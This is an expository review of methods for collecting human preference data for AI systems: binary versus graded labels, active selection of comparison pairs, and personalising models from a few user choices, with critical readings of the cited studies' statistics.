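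The ranking comes from a counting method, which adds up the values of k and puts the first option ahead if the total is positive. For binary choices, each answer counts as 1 or −1. How reliable the total is depends on the signal-to-noise ratio of a single answer, which is its squared average divided by its variance:

signal-to-noise ratio = tanh²(φ(γ)) / (1/S + 1 − tanh²(φ(γ)))

S is the signal-to-noise ratio of the strength alone. In binary choices the strength never varies, so 1/S is zero.

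Under the link φ(γ) = γ/2, the direction of a choice follows the Bradley–Terry model, so an option that scores 1 higher than the other wins 73 per cent of the time. The difference between the two options' win rates is tanh(0.5), or 0.462, and its square is 0.214. For binary choices the ratio is 0.214/0.786, or about 0.27. If annotators also report a strength of 1 or 2, each half the time, the strength has an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so S is 9 and 1/S is 0.11. The ratio falls to 0.214/0.898, or about 0.24, so it would take about 114 graded answers to match 100 binary ones.

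The loss grows with the gap, and at a gap of 3 the ratios are 4.5 and 2.8. The loss can also grow with the number of levels. With four levels of strength, the ratio at a gap of 1 can drop as low as 0.18 if stronger answers are never more common than weaker ones.

In Xu and colleagues' simulations with two options, graded answers do better than binary choices until the number of answers passes some threshold. At least part of this advantage arises because the simulations count a total of zero as a failure, and binary votes split evenly more often. With only two answers in the example above, the binary total picks the right option 53 per cent of the time and the graded total 63 per cent. If a coin toss settled the ties, both would be right 73 per cent of the time, because the random strengths in the graded answers only break some ties at random.

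The theorem depends heavily on the counting method, because the loss comes from treating a "much better" as two votes. In this model, the formula for P(k) splits into one factor for direction and one for strength, and the strength carries no information about the gap. So fitting the scores by maximum likelihood, as in the Bradley–Terry model, would give the same scores from graded answers as from binary ones.

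The result also depends on strength being unrelated to the gap. Suppose annotators instead say "much better" when their noisy impression of the difference exceeds 1.5. At a gap of 1, the better option still wins 73 per cent of the time, but 52 per cent of the correct answers are strong, compared with 28 per cent of the wrong ones. The same counting method has a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.33 for graded answers and 0.27 for binary ones, so the strengths help. Whether to collect them depends on whether annotators behave more like this or more like Xu and colleagues' model.

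Xu and colleagues support their model with three datasets: winning margins in basketball, differences between users' film ratings, and differences between GPT-4's ratings of responses. In all three, larger differences are rarer. But these counts pool all the pairs, so they don't test the key assumption that large differences are equally common in close and lopsided pairs.

Their test on real data uses MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. For each pair of popular films, they took the differences between the ratings of users who had seen both, left out equal ratings, and used 70 per cent of the users' differences to predict which film the remaining users preferred. Adding up only the signs of the differences predicted better than adding up the differences themselves. The improvement was highly consistent, with a t-statistic of 18.6, but not necessarily large. The test also somewhat favours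 binary answers, because the quantity to predict is a direction, and the majority direction in one sample is a natural guess for another. Also, the difference between two separate ratings isn't the same as a person's direct judgement of how much better one film is than the other.

### Graded labels in reward models

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, assume the opposite, that the strength of preference an annotator states increases with the gap between the responses. They trained reward models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two public datasets in which annotators compared responses on a seven-level scale. The middle level means the annotator finds the responses about equal or is unsure.

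Developers already had ways to use such labels. The developers of Llama 2 tried requiring a larger score gap for a stronger preference, with margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Others gave strong preferences up to three times the weight of weak ones, or treated "significantly better" as a 95 per cent chance of being better. In each case somebody had to choose the numbers. Afsharrad and colleagues instead place six thresholds along the line of possible score differences, which divide it into seven intervals, one for each label. With logistic noise, the probability that the label falls below a threshold ζ is

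1 / (1 + exp(−(ζ − (r_1 − r_2))))

where r_1 and r_2 are the scores of the two responses. Training finds the scores and the thresholds together. The most successful version makes the thresholds symmetric, so that "better" and "worse" of the same strength need equally large gaps.

The tests covered three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, two training datasets and two benchmarks, for twelve comparisons. The symmetric version had the best average score in seven, one of the older methods in four, and another version with learned thresholds in one. All of these methods use the graded labels, so the comparisons don't show whether grading beats binary choices.

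Only one experiment directly tests whether annotators' stated strengths of preference help, and it used one base model and one dataset. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training, which ignores the strengths, produced a model that ranked 433 pairs wrongly on the benchmark RewardBench. The symmetric version, which uses them, produced one that ranked 282 wrongly, 35 per cent fewer. This large improvement is the best evidence here that the stated strengths help, although each model was trained only once.

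Afsharrad and colleagues also report that when their model was wrong, it scored the wrong response only 0.501 points higher on average, compared with 3.827 for ordinary training. That figure is harder to interpret because the unit of a preference score is arbitrary, and their method includes a penalty that keeps the thresholds, and with them the scores, from growing. Having all its scores closer together would partly explain the model's smaller errors. A fair comparison would require dividing each model's average error by the typical spread of its scores.

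Another of their experiments suggests that the exact strength of a preference matters little. They moved training labels up or down one level at random, so "slightly better" might become "better" or "about equal". These shifts never reverse a preference. When they shifted every label, the RewardBench average was 0.846, compared with 0.843 for clean labels. When they replaced half the labels with random ones, which often reverses the preference, the average fell to 0.757. Training seems to depend on the direction of the preference and perhaps its approximate strength.

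The same experiment gives some idea of how much results vary by chance. The average was 0.808 with three-quarters of the labels moved, lower than with all of them moved. More noise shouldn't improve the results, so differences of about four points can probably arise from the training run alone. Many of the differences between methods in the twelve comparisons are no larger.

The trained model could also predict strength to some extent. On 448 new comparisons from HelpSteer2, it predicted the exact level 30 per cent of the time and came within one level 73 per cent of the time. The best of the models trained with older methods, with thresholds fitted afterwards, reached 16 and 49 per cent. Training on stated strength should not have helped this much if strength were unrelated to the responses, as in Xu and colleagues' model. But these figures also depend on predicting the direction correctly,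 so they don't isolate how well the model predicts strength.

### Using ratings and comparisons together

A developer can also collect both ratings and comparisons. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) puts them on one scale by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary option. The analyst estimates that option's score, θ₀, along with the others. A thumbs up means that the rater preferred the response to the imaginary option, and a thumbs down means the reverse.

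Under the model, ratings are poor at separating very good responses. If two responses have scores 5 and 6 points above θ₀, they get a thumbs up 99.3 and 99.8 per cent of the time, so it would take a huge number of ratings to tell which is better. In a direct comparison, the better one wins 73 per cent of the time. Ratings are more useful for quickly sorting middling and poor responses.

Fageot and colleagues tested combining ratings with comparisons, using simulated judges and 100 items. In the simplest setting, where a rating and a comparison take equal effort and all items matter equally, mixing the formats did not help. Ratings alone, comparisons alone and an even split recovered the scores almost equally well, though comparisons alone did slightly better.

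They then made errors about the best items count far more than errors about the rest, made a few items much better than the others, and collected ratings first so that the system could use them to pick promising items for comparison. When the ratings were yes-or-no, each binary comparison used eight times as much of the budget as a rating, and the items were grouped into five known clusters, ratings alone or comparisons alone reached a correlation of about 0.6 with the true scores at the largest budget. A mix of the two reached more than 0.9, and it made little difference whether comparisons took up 10 or 90 per cent of the budget.

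The gain comes partly from using ratings to choose which pairs to compare. In these runs, the comparisons-only plan had no ratings and chose its pairs at random, so it used most of its budget on items that hardly counted. The budget was also generous, enough for 1,000 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings per item if used only for ratings. Fageot and colleagues acknowledge that getting repeated independent ratings of one item from the same user is unrealistic.

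It is also unclear whether comparing takes more effort than rating. Shah and colleagues found comparing faster than scoring in all seven tasks, while Fageot and colleagues assume that a comparison takes three or eight times as much effort as a rating. They could both be right for different material. An annotator can compare two circles at a glance, but has to read two long responses to compare them and only one to rate it, which by itself would make a comparison take about twice as long. Once the annotator has read both, rating each one as well as choosing between them adds little work.

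## Choosing which pairs to show

An annotator has to read two responses to make one binary choice, so a developer wants to avoid pairs where the choice is easy to guess. Suppose the developer wants to rank 20 responses about carpet. There are 190 possible pairs, but if the annotator is consistent and makes no mistakes, the developer can skip many of them. For example, if the annotator has chosen A over B and B over C, they would also choose A over C.

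### How few answers can suffice

Twenty options can be ranked in 20! different orders, about 2.4 billion billion. An error-free answer can at best halve the number of orders still possible, so a full ranking takes at least log₂(20!) bits, about 61.1, and therefore at least 62 answers in the worst case. A simple procedure that comes close is to add one option at a time to a sorted list, comparing it with the middle option, then with the middle of the upper or lower half, and so on. This takes at most 69 answers, and a more complicated method called merge insertion takes at most 62.

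Finding only the best option takes far fewer answers. The developer keeps the winner of each comparison and pairs it with the next option, which takes 19 answers for 20 options. *Active Learning with Label Comparisons* (Yona, Moran and colleagues, 2022) gives the same count, k − 1 well-chosen comparisons, for an annotator finding the best of k labels for an item.

The halving argument applies to anything a developer wants to find out. Ten error-free answers can distinguish at most 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible sets of preferences.

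Errors reduce these numbers drastically. If each answer is wrong with probability e, it carries at most 1 − H(e) bits, where

H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

H is the entropy, which measures how uncertain a yes-or-no outcome is. It is 1 bit at 50 per cent and 0 when the outcome is certain. With an error rate of 20 per cent, H is 0.72, so an answer carries at most 0.28 bits. Ten answers carry at most 2.8 bits, enough to separate about seven profiles instead of 1,024. Ranking the 20 carpet answers would take about 220 of the annotators' answers. There are only 190 pairs, so annotators would have to judge some more than once.

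Sorting procedures also handle errors badly because they never repeat a question. If placing an option takes five comparisons, the chance that all five answers are right is only 33 per cent.

### The selection loop

A developer who expects errors can track probabilities instead of ruling orders out. Suppose annotators reward one of four things in household answers: brevity, detailed steps, safety warnings or a friendly tone. The developer starts by giving each explanation a probability of 25 per cent and assumes that annotators answer in line with the true one 80 per cent of the time.

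The next step is to work out how much each available pair could teach. This is the entropy of the overall prediction minus the average entropy that would remain if the developer knew the true explanation:

expected information = H(average prediction) − average of H(prediction under each explanation)

If brevity and tone favour the left response in a pair, while steps and warnings favour the right one, the overall prediction is 50 per cent for each response. The expected information is then 1 − 0.72, or 0.28 bits. If only brevity favours the left response, the expected information is 0.21 bits. If all four explanations favour the same response, it is zero, so the pair is not worth showing.

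The developer asks about the pair with the highest expected information gain. If the annotator picks the left response, the probabilities of brevity and tone rise to 40 per cent each, and those of steps and warnings fall to 10 per cent each. Asking about the same pair again would then yield 0.18 bits on average, while a pair that sets brevity and steps against warnings and tone would yield 0.28. If the next answer favours brevity and steps, the probability of brevity rises to 64 per cent.

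The loop continues until one explanation is probable enough, the budget runs out, or no remaining pair is worth the annotator's time. The same loop can adapt questions to a single user, but here all the answers train a shared reward model.

A reward model has too many possible settings to list. *Action*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, describes the common shortcut of finding the best-fitting weights and approximating the uncertainty around them with a bell curve. The chapter also distinguishes measuring preferences from serving users. A developer who wants to measure preferences should ask the questions that reduce uncertainty most, while one who is already serving users also has to show them good responses.

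### Why an even pair is informative

Under the Bradley–Terry model, we can calculate how much one answer reveals about the gap d between two scores. Let p be the probability that the annotator picks the first response, and let y be 1 if that happens and 0 if not. The log-likelihood of the answer is

y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

The derivative of p with respect to d is p(1 − p), so the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to d is y − p. The Fisher information, which measures how much an observation reveals about an unknown number, is the variance of that slope. Since y is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the variance is p(1 − p).

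The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even pair, 0.16 when p is 80 per cent and about 0.01 when p is 99 per cent. After n answers, the typical error in the estimated gap is roughly 1/√(n × p(1 − p)). A hundred answers therefore give a typical error of about 0.2 for an even pair and about 1.0 for a 99 per cent pair.

But a reward model needs to learn which features of a response annotators value, and for this an even pair can be useless. Suppose the score depends on a single feature, such as brevity, with weight β. If the two responses differ by x on that feature, the information about β is

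x² × p(1 − p)

Two nearly identical responses have an x close to zero, so the choice between them provides almost no information about β, even though p is about 50 per cent. If β is 1, the most informative pair has an x of about 2.4, at which the model predicts the choice with 92 per cent confidence. With several features, the best pairs differ a lot on features whose effects roughly cancel out, such as a short response with a small mistake and a long one without it.

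A prediction of 50 per cent is also ambiguous, because the developer may have no idea which response is better or may know that they are equally good. If A wins either 90 per cent or 10 per cent of the time, and both rates are equally likely, one answer gives 0.53 bits of information about which rate is correct. If the developer already knows that A wins half the time, an answer adds no information about the preference. A rule that selects pairs only because their predictions are near 50 per cent treats these two cases the same.

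### Planning all the questions in advance

Optimal experimental design is a branch of statistics for deciding how often to ask each question so that the answers together are as informative as possible. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) applied it to preference data.

Suppose a developer has 2,000 pairs of responses, of which 1,999 differ only in length and one differs only in tone. If the developer chose pairs at random, they would hardly ever ask about tone. An optimal design would use half the questions on the tone pair, because no other pair can show how much tone matters. A theorem that Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz published in 1960 makes such designs practical. It shows that the design that leaves the smallest region of plausible weights also makes the worst prediction as accurate as possible. A computer can find that design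 efficiently, and Mukherjee and colleagues extended the theorem to questions that show several responses at once.

The p(1 − p) term depends on the unknown scores, so Mukherjee and colleagues replaced it with a lower limit. This loses some precision but makes the plan independent of the answers, so the developer can send out all the questions at once. They also tried a version that adapts to the answers, and saw no benefit from it when each question had two options.

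The researchers tested the fixed plan on 2,000 questions from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic, with two responses per question. It ranked the responses as well after 300 answers as the best rival method did after 1,000. On Nectar, where each answer is a ranking of five responses, it did as well after 150 answers as the best rival did after 500. The advantage would probably be smaller with real annotators, because the researchers simulated the answers from the same kind of model that the method assumes. Real annotators also care about things that the 36 features in the Anthropic test leave out.

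### Choosing pairs for a reward model

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, put the p(1 − p) term back and used the current reward model to estimate it. Their rule represents each response by the features in the network's last layer before the score, then selects a batch of pairs that differ in many directions and whose outcomes are still uncertain. After each batch, the developer retrains the reward model and chooses again.

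Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on two Anthropic datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, with responses from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. The optimal-design rule and a variant that takes earlier answers into account learned fastest and gave the most stable results. Choosing the pairs with predictions nearest 50 per cent or those with the largest predicted gap did worse. Smaller batches helped the two best rules, probably because the rules could use a more up-to-date model. They show the advantage as learning curves and don't give a single figure for the labels saved.

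All the methods also improved when pairs could mix responses to different prompts, which makes sense because comparisons within a prompt don't connect the scores of responses to different prompts. However, the experiments used existing reward models in place of human annotators. A reward model can easily compare an answer about carpets with one about trains, but a person may not know what it means to ask which is better.

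Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, borrowed a pairing rule from Swiss chess tournaments, where each round pairs players with similar results so far. Their version pairs the options for which p(1 − p) is highest, where p is the probability that one option beats the other, and drops pairs with predictable outcomes. In simulations with 100 options, it needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Random pairs with a Bradley–Terry fit needed more than 17,500 to outperform it, and the paper's figure of about 86 per cent greater efficiency comes from this difference.

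That large saving concerns a small final improvement, because the methods had already reached similar correlations with the true scores, around 0.96, with 4,950 comparisons, enough to cover every pair once. The simulated options also had no text, so every score had to be learned separately, unlike in a reward model. The pairing rule looks more useful for small budgets, though the developer has to wait for each round's results before sending out the next round.

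### When the largest gap works best

A third study, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), found that uncertainty can be the wrong criterion for choosing pairs. The researchers had 30 language models answer each prompt, used a group of small networks to predict each response's score and the uncertainty of that score, and picked two responses for an AI judge to compare. They updated the predictions with the growing dataset before each new batch.

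To test the finished datasets, they trained a reward model on each one. They also trained a language model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the pairs without a separate reward model. The table gives the improvement over the starting model, averaged over four benchmarks for the language model and measured on RewardBench 2 for the reward model.

| Pair for each prompt | Responses to judge | Language model | Reward model |
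|---|---|---|---|
| Two at random | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| The most uncertain pair (InfoMax) | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two that may be the best (DTS) | 2 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| The best and worst of all 30 (MaxMin) | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| One likely good, one likely bad (DRTS) | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| The largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| A large model's over a small model's (DeltaQwen) | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

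Choosing the most uncertain pair worked worse than choosing at random for the language model and slightly better for the reward model, though the reward model's improvement was just below the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. The rules that look for a large gap did well for both models. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced a better language model than 60,000 random ones, but reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match the full dataset without active selection.

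This is compatible with the p(1 − p) argument because the aims are different. Fisher information measures how precisely the answers determine the scores. DPO needs clear examples of better and worse responses, and a pair can provide one even when the answer was easy to predict. DeltaQwen is an extreme case because it uses no judge and always treats the large model's response as the better one.

The savings also apply only to labels, since generating 30 responses for every prompt still takes a lot of computing. The judge was a language model that rated each response separately. Large gaps might help even more with human annotators, because people would make fewer mistakes, but the experiment didn't test this.

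*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) provides some evidence from people, though in robotics. Participants in its user study were 1.95 times as likely to give the better rating when the system chose questions by their expected information instead of at random. The result was only borderline significant (p ≈ 0.05).

### Are informative questions too hard?

One objection to asking the questions a model is least sure about is that people often find them the hardest. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that even a small difference in quality shifts the answer a little, but tired annotators may just guess. If they guess blindly on half of the evenly matched pairs, the information in each answer falls from 0.25 to about 0.06. An easier pair, with p at 80 per cent and no guessing, gives 0.16 and probably takes less time.

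Simulations with robots show how much the choice of pairs can matter. *PB²* (2025) trains several versions of a controller so that the behaviours it shows a judge are clearly different. When the simulated judge could tell any two behaviours apart, PB² did about as well as another method, QPA. When the judge could not distinguish similar behaviours, PB² scored about 750 on a walking task, compared with around 400 for QPA.

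Very different options can also be hard to compare. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) assume that an annotator's answers are unreliable both when two items are nearly identical and when they have little in common. Their method computes the ideal pair instead of searching a list of existing pairs, then looks for a suitable real pair if necessary. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to construct questions like this. Learning from whatever noisy comparisons are available is hard in general, but choosing the comparisons makes it efficient. The paper also notes the common complaint that people may not understand artificial options.

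*Comparing Comparisons* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a distinguishability query, which shows the annotator two pairs and asks which is easier to judge. The annotator then gives a preference for that pair only and skips the harder one. The query also tells the developer something about the strength of a preference. If someone finds it easier to choose between two carpet answers than between two train answers, their preference between the carpet answers is probably stronger.

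*Comparing Comparisons* reports faster learning and easier questions than earlier methods on tasks where robots learn to move or handle objects. It is less clear that the idea would save effort with chatbots, because the annotator still has to read four responses to give two binary answers, the same as for two ordinary comparisons. A pair may also be easy for reasons unrelated to the gap, such as both responses being short.

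### Where adaptive selection fails

The selection loop can only choose among the explanations it starts with. If annotators penalize factual mistakes but the developer has listed only brevity, steps, warnings and tone, the loop may still assign high confidence to one of those four. It may also never show a pair that would reveal the problem, because that pair wouldn't help distinguish among the four.

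Overconfidence causes similar trouble. If the developer assumes annotators never make mistakes, a single wrong answer reduces the probability of the true explanation to zero, and no later answer can raise it. *Action* warns that an overconfident system stops exploring too early, and that the usual guarantees also fail when preferences change over time.

If the Bradley–Terry model doesn't hold, the fitted scores depend on which pairs annotators judged most often, even with plentiful data. Adaptive selection uses an earlier version of the model to choose those pairs, so two developers who start with different models could question the same annotators and end up with different rankings.

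Early errors are especially risky when scores determine which responses are compared next. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos note that Elo ratings, the chess scores used in several of their methods, depend on the order of the comparisons. A good response that loses its first comparison by chance will next be compared with weaker ones, and beating them is little evidence that it is good. One of their variants uses half its comparisons on random pairs before the tournament begins, but when few comparisons were allowed, it did worse than a Bradley–Terry model fit to random pairs. A method based on the sorting algorithm Quicksort did so badly that they left it out of their charts.

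Pairs chosen for one training method may be poor data for another. DeltaQwen's pairs produced the best language model under DPO, but a reward model trained on them was far worse than one trained on random pairs. The language model's advantage also shrank sharply when Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with two related methods, IPO and SimPO. This matters because developers often keep preference data for longer than the model they collected it for. Including some random pairs makes collection less efficient, but it provides data for the next model that doesn't depend on the previous model's predictions, and a fairer sample for checking the next model's predictions.

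## Learning one person's preferences from a few choices

An assistant adapting to one new user can't ask as many questions as a developer can ask annotators. Few people will make fifty comparisons before getting help with a small task. If the assistant can collect only ten answers, it needs prior information about which differences between users matter. A designer can specify these differences in advance, or the system can learn them from earlier users.

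### Ten pairs of statements

Choice Vectors, a system by Watson and colleagues, shows a new user about ten pairs of statements and asks which statement in each pair fits better. The designer has assigned each pair in advance to a dimension such as formality or sarcasm. If the user chooses casual and friendly communication over professional distance, the system slightly lowers the formality value in that user's stored profile.

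The profile then has to change what the language model writes. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which it transforms layer by layer. To find the direction that corresponds to formality, the developer runs formal and casual texts through the model, averages the activations for each kind and subtracts:

v = average activations for formal texts − average activations for casual texts

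Researchers call v a steering vector. While the model writes a reply, the system adds α × v to the activations at one layer. A positive α makes the reply more formal, and a negative one makes it more casual. The model stays the same, so one copy can serve many users. Watson and colleagues found that using up to three vectors at once added a delay of less than 3 per cent. They limit the size of α because several requests for slightly more directness could otherwise make the replies rude.

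In a pilot study, 20 participants answered about ten questions, usually in under three minutes. According to the article, a single choice took under ten seconds, and the binary format cut drop-out by more than half compared with two earlier versions, a long survey and a chat. Participants also judged text written with and without a steering vector, and 70 to 85 per cent thought the vector brought the style closer to their stated preference.

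The speed is believable, but the pilot didn't test the full process from ten clicks to a better reply. The steering vectors in the style test came from example texts. Several participants supplied two or three texts they liked and two or three they disliked, which is far more information than ten binary answers. The test therefore supports steering from examples, but doesn't show whether the binary answers alone would produce a useful vector.

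The models were GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B, which were weak at following instructions. The questions could be useful even if the vectors are not, because a developer could turn the ten answers into a sentence such as "This user likes casual, short replies" and put it in a current model's prompt. Watson and colleagues concluded that plain text descriptions are still the most reliable way to pass preferences to a language model.

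The sample was also small and may have been biased. The researchers recruited participants through university mailing lists and personal contacts, and these people may be more patient and generous than strangers. Among 20 people, 70 to 85 per cent is 14 to 17. Some people will see their own taste in any noticeable change of tone, so a fair test would also have tried another participant's vector on each person.

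The drop-out claim is just as weakly supported. About 20 per cent of users left the chat version after a few exchanges, so halving that rate in a group of 20 would mean losing two people instead of four. The binary version was also shorter than the survey and had a clearer purpose, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from having only two options.

Watson and colleagues state that binary choices gave quality comparable to finer scales with fewer questions, but their article contains no figures for this comparison. In their example, strongly contrasting statements made it easy to infer whether someone preferred formal or casual language. This is the easiest case for a binary question. A slider would help most with someone who only mildly prefers formal language.

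Asking about each dimension only once also leaves no way to catch a careless click. If one answer in five is wrong, only about 11 per cent of users will have a ten-answer profile with no mistakes.

### Choosing between actual responses

Choosing between statements about style requires people to know their own taste. Someone may pick "I like short answers" and then be annoyed by one. The alternative is to show users two responses to their own question and have them pick the better one, as an annotator would.

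*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) tests UserAlign, a method for learning one person's preferences from a few choices, with real people. UserAlign starts with a pool of 20 answers to a question such as what to cook for dinner, or 40 images for a request such as a videogame hero. It represents each answer as 64 numbers, or each image as 512, and assumes that the user's score for it is a weighted sum of those numbers. At each step, it shows the user the response that currently looks best and the one that could beat it by the most under any weights that still fit the user's choices. It assumes that the user makes no errors, so each choice rules out all the weights that would have predicted the opposite.

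The study had 960 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Some followed their own taste, and others played the role of a person described to them. A comparison method showed random pairs and then fitted the scores in the usual way. At the end, participants compared the selected response with the model's default one. The table gives the percentage who preferred the selected response.

| Task | Choices made | Random pairs | UserAlign |
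|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner, own taste | 5 | 73.3 | 79.2 |
| Dinner, own taste | 10 | 76.7 | 85.8 |
| Dinner, playing a role | 10 | 78.3 | 89.2 |
| Image, own taste | 20 | 79.2 | 82.4 |
| Image, playing a role | 20 | 81.5 | 90.0 |

A response picked at random from the pool beat the default only 42 to 47 per cent of the time, so most of the benefit came from asking people to choose at all. UserAlign's extra 9 points for people choosing their own dinner are a little less than two standard errors, so they are suggestive. Its extra 3 points for images could easily be due to chance. UserAlign also repeatedly shows its leading candidate alongside new ones, so familiarity may have helped that response in the final comparison.

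A session took about seven and a half minutes, which is a lot of effort for one dinner when the user could read 20 short suggestions and choose. Comparisons make more sense with a large pool. In a simulation with 1,000 suggestions, 20 choices were enough to find a suggestion that beat the default 97 per cent of the time. But UserAlign learns about each question separately, so it uses nothing from the dinner session if the same person asks about lunch the next day.

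In the other simulations, GPT-4o-mini played users based on short descriptions of their tastes. UserAlign stopped on its own after about 20 choices for text and 49 for images, and its selections beat the default 95 to 100 per cent of the time. The method assumes that users make no errors, which suited these simulations because the researchers set the model to give its most likely answer each time. Without that assumption, the method used all 199 permitted questions in the dinner task and reached only 85 per cent. Part of its speed therefore depends on an assumption that real users won't always meet, because they sometimes misclick or change their minds.

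### Borrowing from earlier users

To learn something that carries over to the next question, a developer can assume that people differ along a limited set of shared dimensions:

score of response x for user u = w₁ × f₁(x) + w₂ × f₂(x) + … + w_k × f_k(x)

The f's measure properties of a response, such as length or formality, and are the same for everyone. The w's are the user's own weights. A developer can use many people's choices to learn the properties and which weights tend to go together. The developer then only has to use a new user's choices to work out where that person lies among the others.

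Suppose that half of earlier users like detail. Among those who do, 80 per cent also like worked examples, compared with 30 per cent of the rest. Before the first question, a new user has a 55 per cent chance of liking examples. The user then picks a detailed response over a brief one, and such choices reflect the real preference 80 per cent of the time. The chance that this user likes detail rises from 50 to 80 per cent. Even without a question about examples, the chance that they like those rises from 55 to 70 per cent.

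*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPE, a system built on this principle. Users rate how much they want something, such as humour or formal definitions, from 1 to 5, or say they have no preference, so the questions aren't binary. CAPE learns from complete profiles of earlier users, then asks a new user five questions and predicts their other preferences. After asking about conversational tone, for example, it may ask about formal definitions if the user strongly rejected that tone, or about humour if they wanted it.

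All the users were simulated. Bose and colleagues scored the final answers on a scale where 0 is a generic answer and 100 is one written with the user's full profile. CAPE averaged 80.8 across four sets of problems, compared with 68.5 for a language model that had learned to ask questions through reinforcement learning. The model trained with reinforcement learning often asked everyone nearly the same questions, regardless of their earlier responses.

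A baseline that uses no questions and assigns every user the population's average preferences averaged 75.5 over the four sets, so CAPE's five questions added only about 5 points. When Bose and colleagues removed the learned links between preferences, asking more questions barely improved on this baseline. Choosing the questions adaptively had a smaller effect, since five chosen questions did as well as six random ones.

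*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) tested the same idea with strictly binary choices. Each simulated student asks a tutor 24 questions. The tutor can answer in six styles, including rigorous proofs, worked examples and guiding questions. It shows two answers to each question, and the student picks one. The tutor starts with no data and learns from 350 students who arrive one after another.

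Puech and colleagues count a loss whenever either displayed answer is worse than the student's favourite among the six, so a question asked only to learn something adds to the loss. Their method, CODuel, shares information across students. It removed 44 to 48 per cent of the avoidable loss that random pairs would have caused, compared with 27 to 30 per cent when it learned about each student from scratch. Sharing helped more as the method saw more students. Compared with learning from scratch, it reduced the loss by 14 to 16 per cent among the first quarter of students and by 27 to 31 per cent among the last quarter.

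Data from earlier users can also make the system's predictions worse. In one simulation where the users had nothing in common, using data from earlier users raised the loss by 13 per cent. CODuel avoids this by using the population model only when that model has been better at predicting past users' choices. However, this check averages over users, so CODuel can still use the population model when it is wrong about a new student. Puech and colleagues accept that an average gain doesn't imply a gain for every kind of student.

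A language model played the students, so the researchers checked its choices against those of two people, who judged 204 comparisons on behalf of the described students. The model agreed with each person on 73 or 74 per cent of the comparisons, and the two people agreed with each other on 70 per cent. This suggests that the model could play a described student about as well as they could. It doesn't show that real students' preferences are linked in the same way, and learning across users depends on those links. Real students also may not learn most from the style they prefer.

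### What real users' past choices predict

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, used choices that real people had already made. Some came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two unnamed models, and others from PRISM, an international study of conversations with chatbots. They kept users with at least five comparisons and focused on pairs that a group of AI judges disagreed about. This left 131 Arena users and 723 PRISM users, and the median Arena user had made only seven comparisons.

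In SynthesizeMe, a language model guesses why a user made each choice. The system keeps the guesses that help predict the user's other choices and summarises them in a short description of the user. An AI judge then reads this description and a few of the user's past choices, and predicts which of two new responses the user will prefer.

With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge, accuracy on Arena choices rose from 56.7 to 62.0 per cent, though each figure has a margin of about 4 points. On PRISM it rose from 54.4 to 57.0 per cent, with a margin of just over 1 point. The past choices seem to matter more than the description. The description alone did not improve accuracy on either dataset, and past choices alone did at least as well as both together. Past choices also predicted PRISM users' preferences better than demographic details did. On Arena, each additional comparison from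 a user raised accuracy by almost 0.8 points.

Ryan and colleagues also trained a reward model without any information about who was choosing, using thousands of comparisons from the same two platforms. Its accuracy was 71.5 per cent on Arena and 63.5 per cent on PRISM. Adding the personal descriptions raised these figures by less than a point, well within the margin of error. Earlier personal reward models, including one that places each user among a set of shared types, reached at most 60.6 per cent on Arena and 58.3 per cent on PRISM.

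The impersonal model had an advantage because it learned from the full data, before the researchers filtered them. But the filter was meant to keep choices on which people's tastes differ, and that should have favoured the personal models. The impersonal model's performance, together with the population-average result for CAPE, suggests that people like many of the same things in an answer. A personal model is only worth the user's effort if it beats a good impersonal one, and comparisons with a generic answer or an untrained judge don't test that.

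### How many dimensions there are

Ten answers can cover ten dimensions once each, or three dimensions about three times each. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) looked for a short list of dimensions that could explain 18,319 Arena choices. They showed GPT-4o each pair of responses, told it which one the person had chosen, and asked for the likely reasons. GPT-4o produced 4,469 different labels. Merging similar labels and dropping rare groups left 21 categories, which covered more than 89 per cent of the labels. Clarity appeared in 48 per cent of the choices, thoroughness in 39 per cent, accuracy in 29 per cent and conciseness in 15 per cent.

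Fifty raters then explained choices that other people had made, selecting from a list of possible reasons. They selected the reason GPT-4o had given over 70 per cent of the time, and "other" only about 8 per cent of the time. So the 21 categories work well as a vocabulary for explaining choices.

Vodrahalli and colleagues say that the categories capture over 89 per cent of the variation in preferences across individuals. Their count of labels doesn't establish this, because they didn't measure whether each person's choices followed a stable profile or how much profiles differed. Even a common reason for choosing an answer can be useless for telling people apart. For example, almost everyone wants answers to be clear and accurate. The useful dimensions for personalisation are those on which people disagree, such as how much thoroughness they would give up for brevity.

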